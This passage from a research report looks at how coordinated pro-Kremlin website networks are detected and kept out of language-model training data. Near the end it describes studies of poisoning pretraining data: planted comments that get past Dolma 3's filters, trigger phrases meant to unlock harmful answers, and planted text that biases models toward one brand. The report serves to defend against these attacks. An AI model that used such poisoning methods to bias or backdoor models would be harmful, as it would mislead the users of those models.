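The result depends on what "at random" means. The crudest version spreads posts evenly over the whole period of activity, so two people who both post after work look coordinated. A second version keeps each account's usual hours. A third draws times from the moments when anyone in the data shared the item, so a rush of posts after big news no longer counts as suspicious. For websites, the third version would compare two outlets' publication times with those of all outlets that ran the story.

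The researchers tried four such versions on 26 already identified and labelled influence operations, and sorted the results by type of action, such as sharing a link or using a hashtag. The crudest version found a signal strong enough for easy detection in 84 percent of these cases, and the strictest in 36 percent. The strictest version dismisses some real coordination along with the coincidences. It also works poorly when only two accounts in the data shared an item, because there are no others to compare them with.

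Links can also be evidence of coordination. Sites in a network may link to one another to improve their search rankings, as the link schemes in the previous section did, or link to the same unusual set of pages, as the five Pravda sites did. Ordinary links between sites are weak evidence, because newspapers with a common owner also promote each other. A redirect is much stronger evidence, because only someone who controls an address can make it forward visitors elsewhere. Many of the Pravda addresses redirected to one another.

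### From pairs to networks

Each of these signals connects two sites at a time. To find a whole network, researchers draw a graph of the sites, with thicker lines where the evidence is stronger. Horne, Nørregaard and Adali (2019), in *Different Spirals of Sameness*, did this with 713,000 articles from 194 news sources:

1. They compared all articles published within the same five days, giving more weight to rare words, and kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.85 out of 1.
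2. They treated the earlier article as the original. An article that matched several earlier ones counted as a copy of the most similar.
3. They drew an arrow from each source to every source that copied it, with a weight equal to the number of copied articles.
4. They divided the sources into groups with more copying inside them than chance would predict.

A program compares how many articles each site copied from another with the number expected by chance. Suppose the graph contains 1,000 copied articles, of which site A copied 200 and site B was the source of 50. If copying were random, A would have taken 200 × 50/1,000 = 10 articles from B. If it took 40, the surplus is 30. The program tries different groupings of sites and keeps the one with the largest total surplus within groups, a measure called modularity.

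The result was five groups, which roughly matched American mainstream media, British mainstream media, left-wing blogs, right-wing and conspiracy sites, and a mix of Russian state media and conspiracy sites. But the *New York Times*, MSNBC and *The Atlantic* were grouped with the right-wing and conspiracy sites, because several of those sites had copied their articles. The direction of the arrows shows that this was a mistake, since none of the three had copied anything from the group.

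In *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025) collected 29 million articles from 4,076 English-language news sites over 18 months and used embeddings to sort them into 146,000 stories. They then used a program to infer from the order of publication which sites tended to follow which. To look for coordination, they took 40,325 stories published mainly by sites of low or mixed reliability and grouped the sites.

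One group contained 338 sites with names such as southindynews.com and northalaskanews.com. They looked like local newspapers but largely repeated the same text. The researchers found in WHOIS records that all 338 had the same registrar, and established that one company, Metric Media, owned them. The company publishes automatically generated articles and promotes right-wing views.

That is a success, but the program also found three other large groups that had no hidden owner: 885 fairly mainstream and tabloid sites, 492 local news sites and 334 international ones. It had grouped sites that cover similar stories, and a person had to work out which group had a hidden owner. All the sites came from existing lists, so the method revealed a connection between known sites but would not have discovered a new site.

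Iannucci and colleagues show that this problem is general. Their programs found an unusually dense group of accounts in nearly every case, whether or not that group was the influence operation. In ten cases where their theory predicted detection was impossible, the main method always found a dense group, but the group never matched the operation better than a random selection would. They also note that even a random graph can have high modularity. A tight cluster is therefore a reason to investigate, but isn't evidence of coordination by itself.

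Their theory also gives a rough idea of how large a network has to be before a fast program can find it. With n sites in total and k in the network, the average score between the network's members needs to be above:

√n / (k − 1)

(For very large networks, a different formula gives an even lower threshold.) Among 10,000 sites, a network of 100 needs an average score of about 1 to be detectable, which corresponds to a typical p-value of 0.13. No single pair would look suspicious. A network of ten needs an average of about 11, or a typical p-value of roughly one in 180,000. Large networks like Pravda are therefore much easier to detect than small ones, provided that the members all behave alike and the scores of different pairs are independent. Neither assumption holds fully in real data.

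### How accurate are the published methods?

Results depend heavily on where researchers set the threshold. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) describes a search for accounts that shared the same images. The researchers chose a strict threshold, at which 98 percent of matches were correct but the program found only 64 percent of the exact duplicates. The table compares these figures with results from the other studies.

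| Study | Task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hounsel and colleagues | Flagging new disinformation sites, live trial | 5% | Not measured |
| Richard and colleagues | Matching messages with the same meaning | 99% | 99% |
| *Israel-Hamas War on X* | Matching duplicate images | 98% | 64% |
| Hanley and Durumeric | Grouping news articles by event | 79% | 90% |
| Iannucci and colleagues | Finding an operation's accounts, all signals combined | 4–22% | Not reported |

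Programs are good at matching two texts or images but much worse at finding the people behind them. None of these figures measures how well a program finds whole networks of websites, which is what a developer would most like to know.

The 4 to 22 percent is a reason not to simply add up signals. Iannucci and colleagues did better with one type of action at a time, although combining several types should in theory make an operation easier to find. Different members of an operation did different things, and the combined data also contained dense groups of ordinary accounts. The researchers' best result was for accounts that reposted the same post, with a median F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of 0.62. The best of 20 earlier methods had a median of 0.39. The new method had some help, because they gave it the number of accounts to look for.

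### Ordinary sites that look coordinated

News agencies cause the most false alarms. Hundreds of newspapers pay the Associated Press or Reuters for the right to print the same articles. In *An Exploration of Verbatim Content Republishing by News Producers* (2018), 67 of 92 news sources had copied an article word for word or had one copied. Copied text looks the same whether a mainstream outlet or a conspiracy site publishes it. *Tell Me Who Your Friends Are* (2021) notes that mainstream outlets copy articles to publish quickly, while conspiracy sites may do it to spread false stories, create uncertainty about an event or earn money from clicks.

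It works better to keep news agency articles in the comparison and check what else two sites have in common. Two customers of the news agency TASS would not normally also copy the same obscure Telegram channels within minutes of each other. The usual remedy is to leave agency articles out, but for the Pravda network this would remove a lot of good evidence, because TASS is one of its main sources.

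Local newspaper chains are a harder case because they really are coordinated. One company owns the papers, uses the same template and certificate for all of them, and fills their pages with the same national news. But an honest chain says who owns it, so an investigator can check the "about" pages and company records. When the chain's papers print the same article, a search system can still count them as one source without treating any of them as propaganda.

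When sites share a hosting company, a trace they have in common is stronger evidence of coordination if it is rare, which an investigator can check against a comparison group. If half of a few hundred unrelated sites from the same company have the same certificate or page theme as the suspects, the trace is worthless. It is also sensible to require two traces of different kinds, such as copied text and a shared account number, before linking two sites. This will miss careful operators, but for an automatic exclusion list that is usually better than wrongly linking a site, which can exclude every site connected to it.

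### Coordination, falsehood and state control

Sites that share an operator don't necessarily publish false articles. Most of the older Portal Kombat sites published harmless local news for years, and the Metric Media sites repeated an article that correctly reported that more than half of Americans were fully vaccinated against Covid-19. Hanley and colleagues say that their system doesn't judge whether stories are accurate and that people still have to check them. A lone blogger can also publish false claims without coordinating with anyone.

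Showing that a state is responsible takes still more evidence. VIGINUM confirmed that TigerWeb and its directors were involved in creating the network, but thought the company might be working for an unidentified client. VIGINUM also suggested a possible connection with Inforos, another group of Russian websites, which the United States says is run by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

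The evidence for that connection is mixed. Both networks focused on Crimea, and the French Pravda site republished a Telegram channel belonging to a regular writer for an Inforos site. Both also nearly stopped creating sites between late 2013 and late 2018, but VIGINUM offers a more ordinary explanation for TigerWeb's pause, which is that Shevchenko took a job at a Crimean government enterprise in 2015 and was then setting up his company. The agency called the link a hypothesis that it could not formally confirm.

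VIGINUM also saw 304 automated accounts from a different Russian campaign, known as RRN or Doppelgänger, share six links to Pravda articles. This shows that the campaign's operators found the articles useful, but they could have copied the links from a public website without contacting TigerWeb.

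## Judging single documents on trusted sites

Excluding every site in a disinformation network won't block a claim repeated on other sites. In April 2025, reporters asked Microsoft's Copilot whether Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, a story based on a staged video. Copilot's answer included reports of such a video, a note that some viewers doubted it, and a reference to an article on American Military News, according to The Washington Post's *Russia seeds chatbots with lies* (2025). That article cited an influencer who writes for RT. An exclusion list containing RT and every Pravda domain would not have blocked it.

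A developer could add American Military News to the list, but would then lose everything else on the site. The alternative is to judge each page by its text, which can catch bad pages and keep good ones regardless of the site's overall quality. This takes far more computing than looking up a domain, and somebody has to define what counts as a bad page.

### The SWARM dataset

Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, compared the two approaches on the same set of search results, which they put together as follows:

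1. They chose twenty narratives that recur in Russian state media and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether sanctions against Russia mainly harm the EU.
2. For each narrative they wrote one neutral search query and one that assumed the narrative was true. Native speakers translated the queries, for a total of nine languages.
3. On January 29 and 30, 2024, scripts imitating human users in six countries entered the queries into Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo. They collected 30,265 different web addresses.
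4. The researchers sampled 300 results per language and kept the 2,183 pages whose text they could extract and assess.
5. Two trained coders read each page in English translation and decided whether it supported the narrative. A third coder settled disagreements.

The coders counted a page as supporting a narrative if it clearly answered yes to the question. Quoting Russian officials without context or counterargument was enough. They counted pages that debunked the narrative, gave both sides or were about something else as not supporting it. They had to ignore the publisher's reputation.

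In SWARM, 388 pages, or 18 percent, supported a pro-Kremlin narrative, with shares ranging from 8 percent in Hindi to 36 percent in Russian. An ordinary user would probably see a lower share, because slightly more than half of the results came from the loaded queries. The searches also took place before the Pravda network had published most of its articles, so SWARM provides little evidence about that network. It measures how often a pro-Kremlin message turns up in search results, regardless of who wrote the page.

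### What an exclusion list finds

For the domain-based approach, Tonneau and colleagues merged four public lists of Russian propaganda sites and flagged every page from a listed domain. This flagged about 319 pages, or 15 percent of the total, and 137 of them supported a narrative, so precision was 43 percent (137/319). Recall was 35 percent, since 388 pages in total supported a narrative (137/388).

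The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) by taking their harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of two numbers and then takes the reciprocal of the result:

1/F1 = ½ (1/P + 1/R), so F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of wrong flags and FN the number of misses, then P = TP/(TP + FP) and R = TP/(TP + FN). Substituting these gives:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

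The exclusion list correctly flagged 137 pages, wrongly flagged about 182, and missed 251. Its F1 is 274/(274 + 182 + 251), or 0.39.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays low if either one is low. A filter that flagged all 2,183 pages would be useless, but it would have a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 18 percent, for an ordinary average of 59 percent. Its F1 would be only 0.30. The exclusion list's F1 of 0.39 is not much better.

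The list did much better on some kinds of site than on others:

| Kind of site | Pages | Supporting a narrative | Found by the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| News outlets | 1,312 | 267 | 109 |
| Blogs | 202 | 51 | 11 |
| Research institutes | 188 | 30 | 1 |
| Government sites | 85 | 16 | 5 |
| Social media | 36 | 12 | 10 |
| International organisations | 115 | 3 | 0 |
| Wikipedia | 105 | 3 | 0 |
| Fact-checkers | 12 | 1 | 0 |
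| Other | 128 | 5 | 1 |

(The figures for blogs and research institutes are shaky, because only about half of the sites in these two groups that the researchers checked were in the right category.)

Flagging the ten social media pages is less of a success than it looks, because the list works by domain. It must include whole platforms, so it would also flag harmless posts on them.

Tonneau and colleagues report that 173 of the 251 missed pages (69 percent) were on "mainstream" news, government, international or fact-checking sites. That makes the problem sound worse than the data show, because "mainstream" here describes the type of site, not its quality. News sites accounted for 158 of the 173 pages, and a small pro-Kremlin news site would count as mainstream if none of the four lists included it. Two of the lists date from 2017 and 2019, so a newer list would probably have found more of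 the missed pages.

But no reasonable list would have caught everything. One of the missed pages was a commentary in the German national daily *taz*, which argued that sanctions hurt Europe rather than Russia. A developer who excluded *taz* because of that commentary would also lose everything else the newspaper publishes.

The list also worked much better in some languages than in others. It found 69 percent of the supporting pages in Russian but only two of 54 in German. In Hindi it flagged about 33 pages, only one of which supported a narrative.

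### Classifiers and language models

Tonneau and colleagues tested two kinds of program that read the text. The first kind, a supervised classifier, learns from pages that people have labelled. The researchers trained three classifiers on four fifths of the pages and tested them on the rest, then rotated the fifths until they had tested every page. The second kind was an ordinary language model, which received the question, the text and instructions to answer 1 for support or 0 for anything else. It was not trained on SWARM's labels.

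| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every page | 18% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Exclusion list | 43% | 35% | 0.39 |
| Classifier: logistic regression on embeddings | 36% | 68% | 0.47 |
| Classifier: XLM-R | 42% | 64% | 0.51 |
| Classifier: SetFit | 61% | 44% | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 79% | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57% | 77% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 65% | 76% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 69% | 0.71 |
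| GPT-5.4, pages in their original language | 76% | 70% | 0.73 |

In its best run, GPT-5.4, the largest OpenAI model in the test, found about 272 of the 388 supporting pages, missing three in ten, and wrongly flagged about 86 others. It made twice as many correct flags as the exclusion list and fewer than half as many wrong ones.

Its lead over the much smaller GPT-5-nano is within the margin of error. Different models did best in different languages, but picking the best model and input for each language would raise the average F1 only to 0.74. Giving a model the original text instead of an English translation changed its F1 by at most 0.02.

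Classifiers trained for this sort of task usually do at least as well as language models that weren't. Here the classifiers had only 388 supporting pages to learn from, across nine languages, and they read only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each page. The shortage of examples is probably the bigger reason they did worse, because cutting the text to the same length for the two Qwen models lowered those models' F1 by no more than 0.03. A developer with many thousands of labelled pages might get much better results from a classifier, which would also be cheaper to run on a large corpus.

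### Discussing a narrative and endorsing it

Most of the models' mistakes came from treating a page about a narrative as a page in favour of it. GPT-5-nano's wrong flags were concentrated on a few questions, including whether Russia protects children from "gay propaganda" and whether Western media censor important information. A neutral report on Russia's law against such "propaganda" has to mention that the government presents the law as protecting children, so the report contains all the elements of the narrative without endorsing it. Fact-checks are presumably at risk too, since they have to repeat a claim to refute it.

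The model's misses were fewer and mostly concerned the economy, where a page can suggest that Russia is doing well without ever stating it.

Tonneau and colleagues suggest making the model quote the passage that endorses the narrative before it answers. They haven't tested this, but it seems promising, because a neutral report contains no such passage to quote. They fixed their prompt in advance and didn't try to improve it, so a developer who refined it could probably score above 0.73.

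Precision would be lower on a collection with fewer supporting pages. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about 4.8 percent of the pages that didn't support a narrative. If a developer ran it on 10,000 pages of political news, 200 of which supported a narrative, then at the same error rates it would correctly flag 140 pages and wrongly flag about 470, for a precision of 23 percent. This calculation is too pessimistic for a general web crawl, because a decent model won't mistake unrelated pages, such as recipes, for support of the Kremlin.

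The method also relies on twenty questions that people wrote, and a newly invented story may fit none of them. The Belgian radio station's item about Zelenskyy's supposed phone call is an example, since such a short text may contain nothing that looks wrong. DFRLab doubted it because no other outlet or government had confirmed the call, which a model can't determine from the page alone.

### How far people agree

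The coders often disagreed as well. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. SWARM's alpha is 0.54, so the coders disagreed 46 percent as often as they would have by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.41 for English to 0.62 for Russian, though each of those two figures is based on 70 pages or fewer. None of these figures purely measures independent judgement, because the third coder saw only the pages on which the first two had disagreed.

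The first two coders disagreed on 25 percent of the pages about whether Russia's economy can prosper despite sanctions and 24 percent of those about Western media censorship. They disagreed on only 5 percent of the pages about whether the Ukrainian army has a Nazi ideology and 4 percent of those about whether it is weak because gay people serve in it. The third coder decided in 62 percent of the disputes that the page did not support the narrative, so people tend to make the same mistake as the models, though less often.

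This makes an F1 of 0.73 look somewhat better, since a program that copied one typical coder exactly would also fall short of 1. It also raises doubts about the category. The twenty questions include whether European foreign policy has moral double standards and whether NATO's eastward expansion provoked Russia to attack Ukraine. Many people with no sympathy for the Kremlin would answer yes to the first, and some would answer yes to the second. A page labelled as supporting a narrative expresses a view that Russian state media also promote, but the page may still be accurate, and its author may never have seen Russian propaganda. Tonneau and colleagues call the category contestable and warn that a label on the *taz* commentary is not a verdict on the newspaper.

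That is good enough for measuring what search engines return, but using it as a rule for deleting pages would remove one side of several real political arguments. It would be much safer for a developer to check for specific factual claims, such as the one about the burned effigy, where a page is either wrong or not. The coders' agreement on the more concrete questions suggests that such checks would also be more consistent.

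### Laundering through Wikipedia and X

Whoever wrote the *taz* commentary may have had no contact with any propaganda network. Laundered claims, by contrast, come from such a network, and a link sometimes reveals their origin.

DFRLab and CheckFirst found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on Wikipedia, most of them in the Russian edition (922) and the Ukrainian edition (580). The English edition had 133, and the French, German and Polish editions had fewer than 30 each. The most frequently linked site was crimea-news.com, which DFRLab considers the first version of the network. The total therefore includes a lot of regional news and is a poor measure of how much war propaganda has reached Western Wikipedia readers.

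It is unclear who added the links. The Washington Post thinks the operation probably used human contractors. DFRLab points to bursts of new links in certain months and to biographies of the same people in several languages as signs of coordination. But some of the articles don't seem to fit a Russian campaign. The Ukrainian edition used the links in detailed accounts of Russian military losses and called the war an invasion. It seems more likely that many editors needed a source for a local event and found one of these sites in a search. One would also expect bursts of links during a war, when editors write about events as they happen.

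Developers rely heavily on Wikipedia. It made up about 3 percent of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3, according to DFRLab. A model trained on a Wikipedia article learns the sentence that the editor wrote, but if the developer has stripped out the footnotes, a filter can't detect that the sentence cited Pravda.

A link to the network isn't always a bad sign. DFRLab and CheckFirst found links to Pravda domains in 153 Community Notes, the corrections that users write under other people's posts on X. Most of these notes cited the network to debunk it. About 25 dealt with a false story from February 2025 that Ukraine had secretly paid Hollywood stars such as Ben Stiller and Angelina Jolie. Their writers pointed out, for instance, that the supposed E! News video behind the story appeared on none of the channel's own platforms. A filter that penalised every text with a Pravda link would remove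 these corrections, for much the same reason that the language models wrongly flagged neutral reports.

CheckFirst's *"Pravda" Network* compares the 153 notes with 2,018 posts promoting news-pravda.com that the company collected in early 2025, and concludes that Community Notes reached only a small fraction of the material. That is probably true, but the two numbers are weak evidence for it, because CheckFirst counted only notes that link to a Pravda site, and a note can correct a Pravda story without linking to one.

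### Laundering through ordinary websites

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study of English-language sites with links to Pravda articles gives a fuller picture of how writers use them. ISD sorted one page from each of 303 sites:

| How the page treated the Pravda article | Share of pages |
|---|---|
| As a credible source, with no mention of its origin | 81% |
| As Russian, but not as part of an influence operation | 11% |
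| As part of a Russian operation, and disputed it | 3% |
| Link only at the edge of the page, such as in a comment | 5% |

More than three quarters of the pages were on commentary sites, which ranged from personal blogs to established magazines. But the 81 percent also includes 34 sites with over a million visits a month, among them *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes*. Some of the larger sites, including *The Washington Post* and *Newsweek*, mentioned the Russian origin without further comment.

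The study included only sites that had linked to the network, so the 81 percent describes careless linking among those sites, not among news media in general. One page also can't represent a newspaper that publishes hundreds of articles a day. ISD didn't check whether the linked information was false, so an article that linked to a Pravda page for an accurate quotation from a Russian minister would count as treating the network as credible, even if it contained no propaganda.

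ISD describes the pages that gave proper context as less popular than those that treated the network as credible. They drew roughly 9,500 social media reactions and shares in total, against more than 22,000 for the others. But the first group had only about nine pages and the second about 245, so pages with proper context averaged around 1,000 reactions and shares each, compared with around 90 for the others. One widely shared article could account for much of that difference.

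Some sites republish whole articles instead of linking to them. The Alliance for Securing Democracy at the German Marshall Fund (ASD at GMF, 2024) worked with the University of Amsterdam and ISD on the Information Laundromat, a free tool that searches for matching text and technical traces across websites. Its case studies of Russian state material on other sites include a tantric yoga site and Shafaqna, a global news aggregator. Text matching can find such copies regardless of what a site usually covers.

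A propagandist can also exploit a trusted source's reputation without publishing anything on its site. In the leaked files from the Social Design Agency, Baker and Bengani found plans for fake think tanks. One website, for a "World Center for Strategic Studies", carried a summary of a paper presented at the French Institute of International Relations. The summary ended with the conclusion that Europe faced a political and economic crisis, which is not in the original paper. This page would pass a check for reputable citations alone, and catching it would require reading the paper.

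### What Wikipedia and others did

Wikipedia's editors had dealt with Russian propaganda sites before the Pravda links came to light. In December 2019 the English edition deprecated two of them, SouthFront and NewsFront, after one editor proposed it and others could comment. European-Security's *Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Outlets Referenced by Hundreds of Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors then removed most of the existing references. NewsFront was still a common source in the Russian edition.

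Wikipedia's deprecated sources page explains that an editor who tries to cite a deprecated site gets a warning but can dismiss it and save the edit anyway. To block new links, Wikipedia has to put the site on its spam blacklist, which prevents edits containing those links from being saved. Wikimedia also has a global blacklist that covers all its projects, which seems the better fit for a network with links in 44 languages.

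The same page tells editors not to remove existing citations indiscriminately, because reliability depends on the particular content. Editors are therefore supposed to judge each document separately, treating the domain's reputation as a warning. This is slow, and although volunteers can check 1,907 links by hand, a developer can't do the same for billions of pages.

The Social Design Agency's plan to clone Wikipedia would avoid these editors, but the clone would also lose their ongoing work. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, told Baker and Bengani that copies of Wikipedia rarely succeed for long because nobody keeps them up to date. Ruwiki, an openly Russian copy that calls the 2022 massacre in Bucha a "provocation", launched in 2023 and has lasted longer than most.

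CheckFirst called on social media platforms and the Wikimedia Foundation to do more to stop such material from spreading. ISD built a free extension for Chrome and Edge that recolours and labels Pravda pages, which may stop some writers from linking to the network by mistake. But the warning appears only on Pravda sites, so it doesn't help a person who reads the claim in a magazine, or a chatbot that retrieves the magazine's article.

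## Filtering crawled text before training

A page is easiest to delete before training starts. The pipelines that turn crawled pages into training text already discard nearly all of them. But their designers built them to remove spam, pornography and garbled text, and most propaganda articles are none of these.

### What a standard pipeline removes

Commercial developers rarely publish how they prepare their training data, so most of the evidence comes from open projects. *Olmo 3* (2025), one of the most detailed accounts, describes how the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, built a corpus called Dolma 3. The institute started with 104 Common Crawl releases, which run to the end of 2024. Web pages make up about three quarters of the final training text.

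The table follows an English-language Pravda article, such as a translated TASS story, through the pipeline. The last column is inferred from the published rules, not from a test on real Pravda pages.

| Stage | Pages left | Would the article pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion | |
| Address, text and language rules | 38.8 billion | Yes, unless its domain is on the exclusion list |
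| Removing exact copies | 12.8 billion | One copy would |
| Removing near-duplicates | 9.8 billion | One copy of each version would |
| Removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion | Yes |
| Selecting by topic and quality | 3.15 billion | Probably |

After extracting the readable text from each page, the institute excludes pages whose addresses are on a list aimed at spam and adult sites. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes one such list with 4.6 million domains, along with a score for suspicious words in the address. Adding the 97 distinct Pravda sites that the American Sunlight Project counted would lengthen that list by only about 0.002 percent, but somebody has to know which sites to add and keep the list current.

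**Text and language.** The next rules drop pages that are very short or very long, contain too many symbols, repeat themselves or include common spam phrases. A translated news article has none of these faults, though a one-sentence Telegram post might be too short. A language classifier then keeps only English text, which removes the network's non-English editions from Dolma 3, but a multilingual corpus would keep them.

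Some pipelines also filter for toxicity. The original *Dolma* (2024) removed sentences that a classifier rated as toxic, about 1 percent of the data, but a false report written in calm language would pass this filter.

Deduplication is the most effective filter against bulk publishing. The institute first removes identical texts, then uses MinHash to find near-duplicates and keeps only the most recently crawled page from each group, so forty copies of an article become one. If a Pravda page and the original differ only in their headers and footers, the institute may well keep the Pravda page.

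Deduplication misses translations and thorough rewrites of the same text. Some developers also leave in copies that it could catch. According to *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025), FineWeb's developers remove near-duplicates only within each Common Crawl release, so a page that appears in ten releases can stay in the corpus ten times.

Deduplication also removes one of the best signs of a coordinated network, a pattern of copying, so a developer who wants to look for networks should do so before deduplicating. *Olmo 3* cites earlier research that found pages with many duplicates tend to be of higher quality. The institute loses that signal by removing the copies, but a developer who selected pages by their number of duplicates would favor coordinated publication.

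**Quality.** The last filter is a classifier that learned to tell good examples from ordinary web pages. The good examples were mostly chatbot conversations and answers from a forum where people explain things in simple terms. The classifier is a fastText model, a simple program that represents each word or short phrase as a list of numbers and averages these lists into a single list, x. It then calculates:

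score = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

Here w is a list of weights learned from the examples, and w·x is the sum of each weight times the matching number in x. A high score means that the page's wording resembles that of a helpful answer, but the score doesn't measure whether what the page says is true.

The institute sorts the pages into 24 topics, with 20 quality tiers in each, and draws more heavily on the higher tiers. It may use the highest-rated pages several times, so this step could increase a fluent propaganda article's share of the training data.

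Dolma 3 probably contains little Pravda material because it stops at the end of 2024, when, by DFRLab's count, Common Crawl still held very few of the network's articles. A developer who applied the same rules to newer Common Crawl releases would probably collect far more.

Large commercial developers disclose very little about which sources they exclude. Of the companies that responded to NPR's chatbot test, only Meta mentioned filtering training data, and its statement didn't describe the filter or name any excluded sites.

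### TildeOpen's propaganda filter

The Latvian company Tilde made the best-documented attempt to remove propaganda from training data, for its TildeOpen model. Bergmanis and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no one had filtered a language model's training data for state propaganda in this way before.

The team started by applying exclusion lists in every language. The lists covered known disinformation sites, domains banned in the EU and the Pravda network. The team describes the Pravda sites as sanctioned under EU law and calls compliance a legal obligation. The law is less clear than that, but developers can exclude the sites without being legally required to.

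The remaining Russian text still contained a lot of propaganda, so the team added a filter by topic. It used latent Dirichlet allocation, an older statistical method that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities:

P(word in document) = Σ P(word in topic) × P(topic in document)

A topic model looks for the topics that best explain which words occur together in a set of documents. The topics aren't specified in advance, so a person has to work out what each one is from its most typical words. One team used a topic model to group Russian documents into 200 clusters, then removed the clusters with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This deleted about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

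Bergmanis and colleagues justify their topic filter for Russian text by pointing to Russian law. Since March 2022, people in Russia who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine have risked up to 15 years in prison, and in December 2022 the state widened its restrictions on "LGBT propaganda". Because dissent is dangerous, Russian text on these subjects disproportionately reflects the state's view. The team argues that training on this text would lead a model to treat the result of censorship as what Russian speakers think. They didn't apply the filter to other languages, whose media they consider more pluralistic.

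This is a good argument for treating Russian text differently, but the filter is crude. It selects by subject, so it would remove an exiled Russian journalist's report on the war along with RT's. The legal argument also doesn't explain why text about history written long before 2022 should be removed. The team acknowledges that it may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forum discussions.

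The filter can also miss text it should remove. If a Bulgarian or Serbian site that isn't on any list carried a translated Kremlin story, neither step would remove it.

It is unknown whether this filtering changed the model's answers. The cleanest test would be to train a second model without the filter, but training the first took about 1.5 million GPU-hours, and the team says such comparisons would have required too much compute. The team also did not test for political bias, because most of the model's languages lack suitable tests and translated American ones would be misleading. It warns that the model may still produce Russian propaganda.

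The lack of a ready-made test is a fair reason to skip a full bias evaluation in 34 languages, but a weaker reason not to ask TildeOpen and a few similar models several dozen questions about known Pravda stories. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the filter's effect, but it would show whether TildeOpen repeats the stories less often than the others.

### How much gets past the filters

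An exclusion list can't stop people from posting propaganda in the comments on other people's websites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such comments would survive Dolma 3's filters. Its method, HalfLife, replaces the comments on saved Common Crawl pages with short test texts and processes the pages as a developer would, without posting anything on live sites.

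The estimate multiplies three shares:

1. Of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4 percent had comments.
2. Text extraction kept the test comment in 71.9 percent of cases.
3. Of the pages that still contained the comment, 5.5 percent passed every filter. The general text rules let through 28.8 percent, the English-language rules 40.4 percent of those, and the quality classifier 47.1 percent of the rest.

share of crawled pages = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

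If every page with comments carried a test text, about 0.13 percent of all crawled pages would bring one into the corpus. No real campaign would come close to that figure, which assumes a comment on every available page. Wikipedia makes up 0.067 percent of Dolma 3's documents, but the two figures are only roughly comparable, because the first is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of the finished corpus.

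The filters mostly removed pages for reasons unrelated to the test comments, so the 5.5 percent survival rate doesn't show that they protect well against such comments. Many pages weren't in English. Without the language rules, the rate would be about 13.6 percent (0.288 × 0.471), assuming that the stages work independently. Pages with their original comments survived 7.2 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate for pages with test comments.

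The quality formula helps explain this because it averages over all the words on a page. A comment of about 38 words on a page of 1,000 makes up less than 4 percent of the average. One page with a comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia still scored almost 300 times the threshold for its topic. Deduplication didn't affect survival either, because it compared whole pages, and the pages containing the comments were all different.

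Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl data, so advertisements did not give propagandists a way to get text into the crawl. Most advertisements load through JavaScript, which kept them out of the saved pages, as it did the Glassbridge articles.

These results are for comments on ordinary websites. The same text rules would apply to a page on a propaganda site, and a domain blocklist could also exclude the page if the developer had listed the site.

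### Rewriting by a language model

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test whether this would remove planted text, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia.

| What the planted text contained | Still there after rewriting |
|---|---|
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |
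| A trigger phrase meant to unlock harmful answers | 6.7% |
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |

Rewriting crawled text is a good defence against strange strings because a paraphrase is unlikely to keep them, but it does not protect well against propaganda because a faithful paraphrase preserves the page's claims. It may even make propaganda harder to filter out later by removing clumsy translations and other stylistic clues.

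### Does the surviving text change a model?

The same researchers trained models of five sizes on Dolma 3 web text mixed with small amounts of planted text that favoured one brand over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. An unbiased model would score about 50 percent, and the models trained without planted text scored between 52 and 55 percent.

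The researchers tested each model before and after instruction tuning, the later training on example conversations that turns a raw model into an assistant. The tuning data contained no planted text. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the score at each share of the training text.

| Model size (parameters) | Before tuning, 0.001% planted | Before tuning, 0.1% planted | After tuning, 0.001% planted | After tuning, 0.1% planted |
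|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, even one part in 100,000 had a clear effect, and the effect was larger in larger models. Model size may not be the cause, because the researchers also gave larger models more training text. The same percentage therefore meant about twenty times as many planted words for the largest model as for the smallest.

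After tuning, most of the effect was gone in the two largest models. This is reassuring for chatbots, which all go through such tuning, but less so for companies that build products on untuned models. With only 20 test comparisons for each pair of brands, a shift of two or three points could easily be noise.

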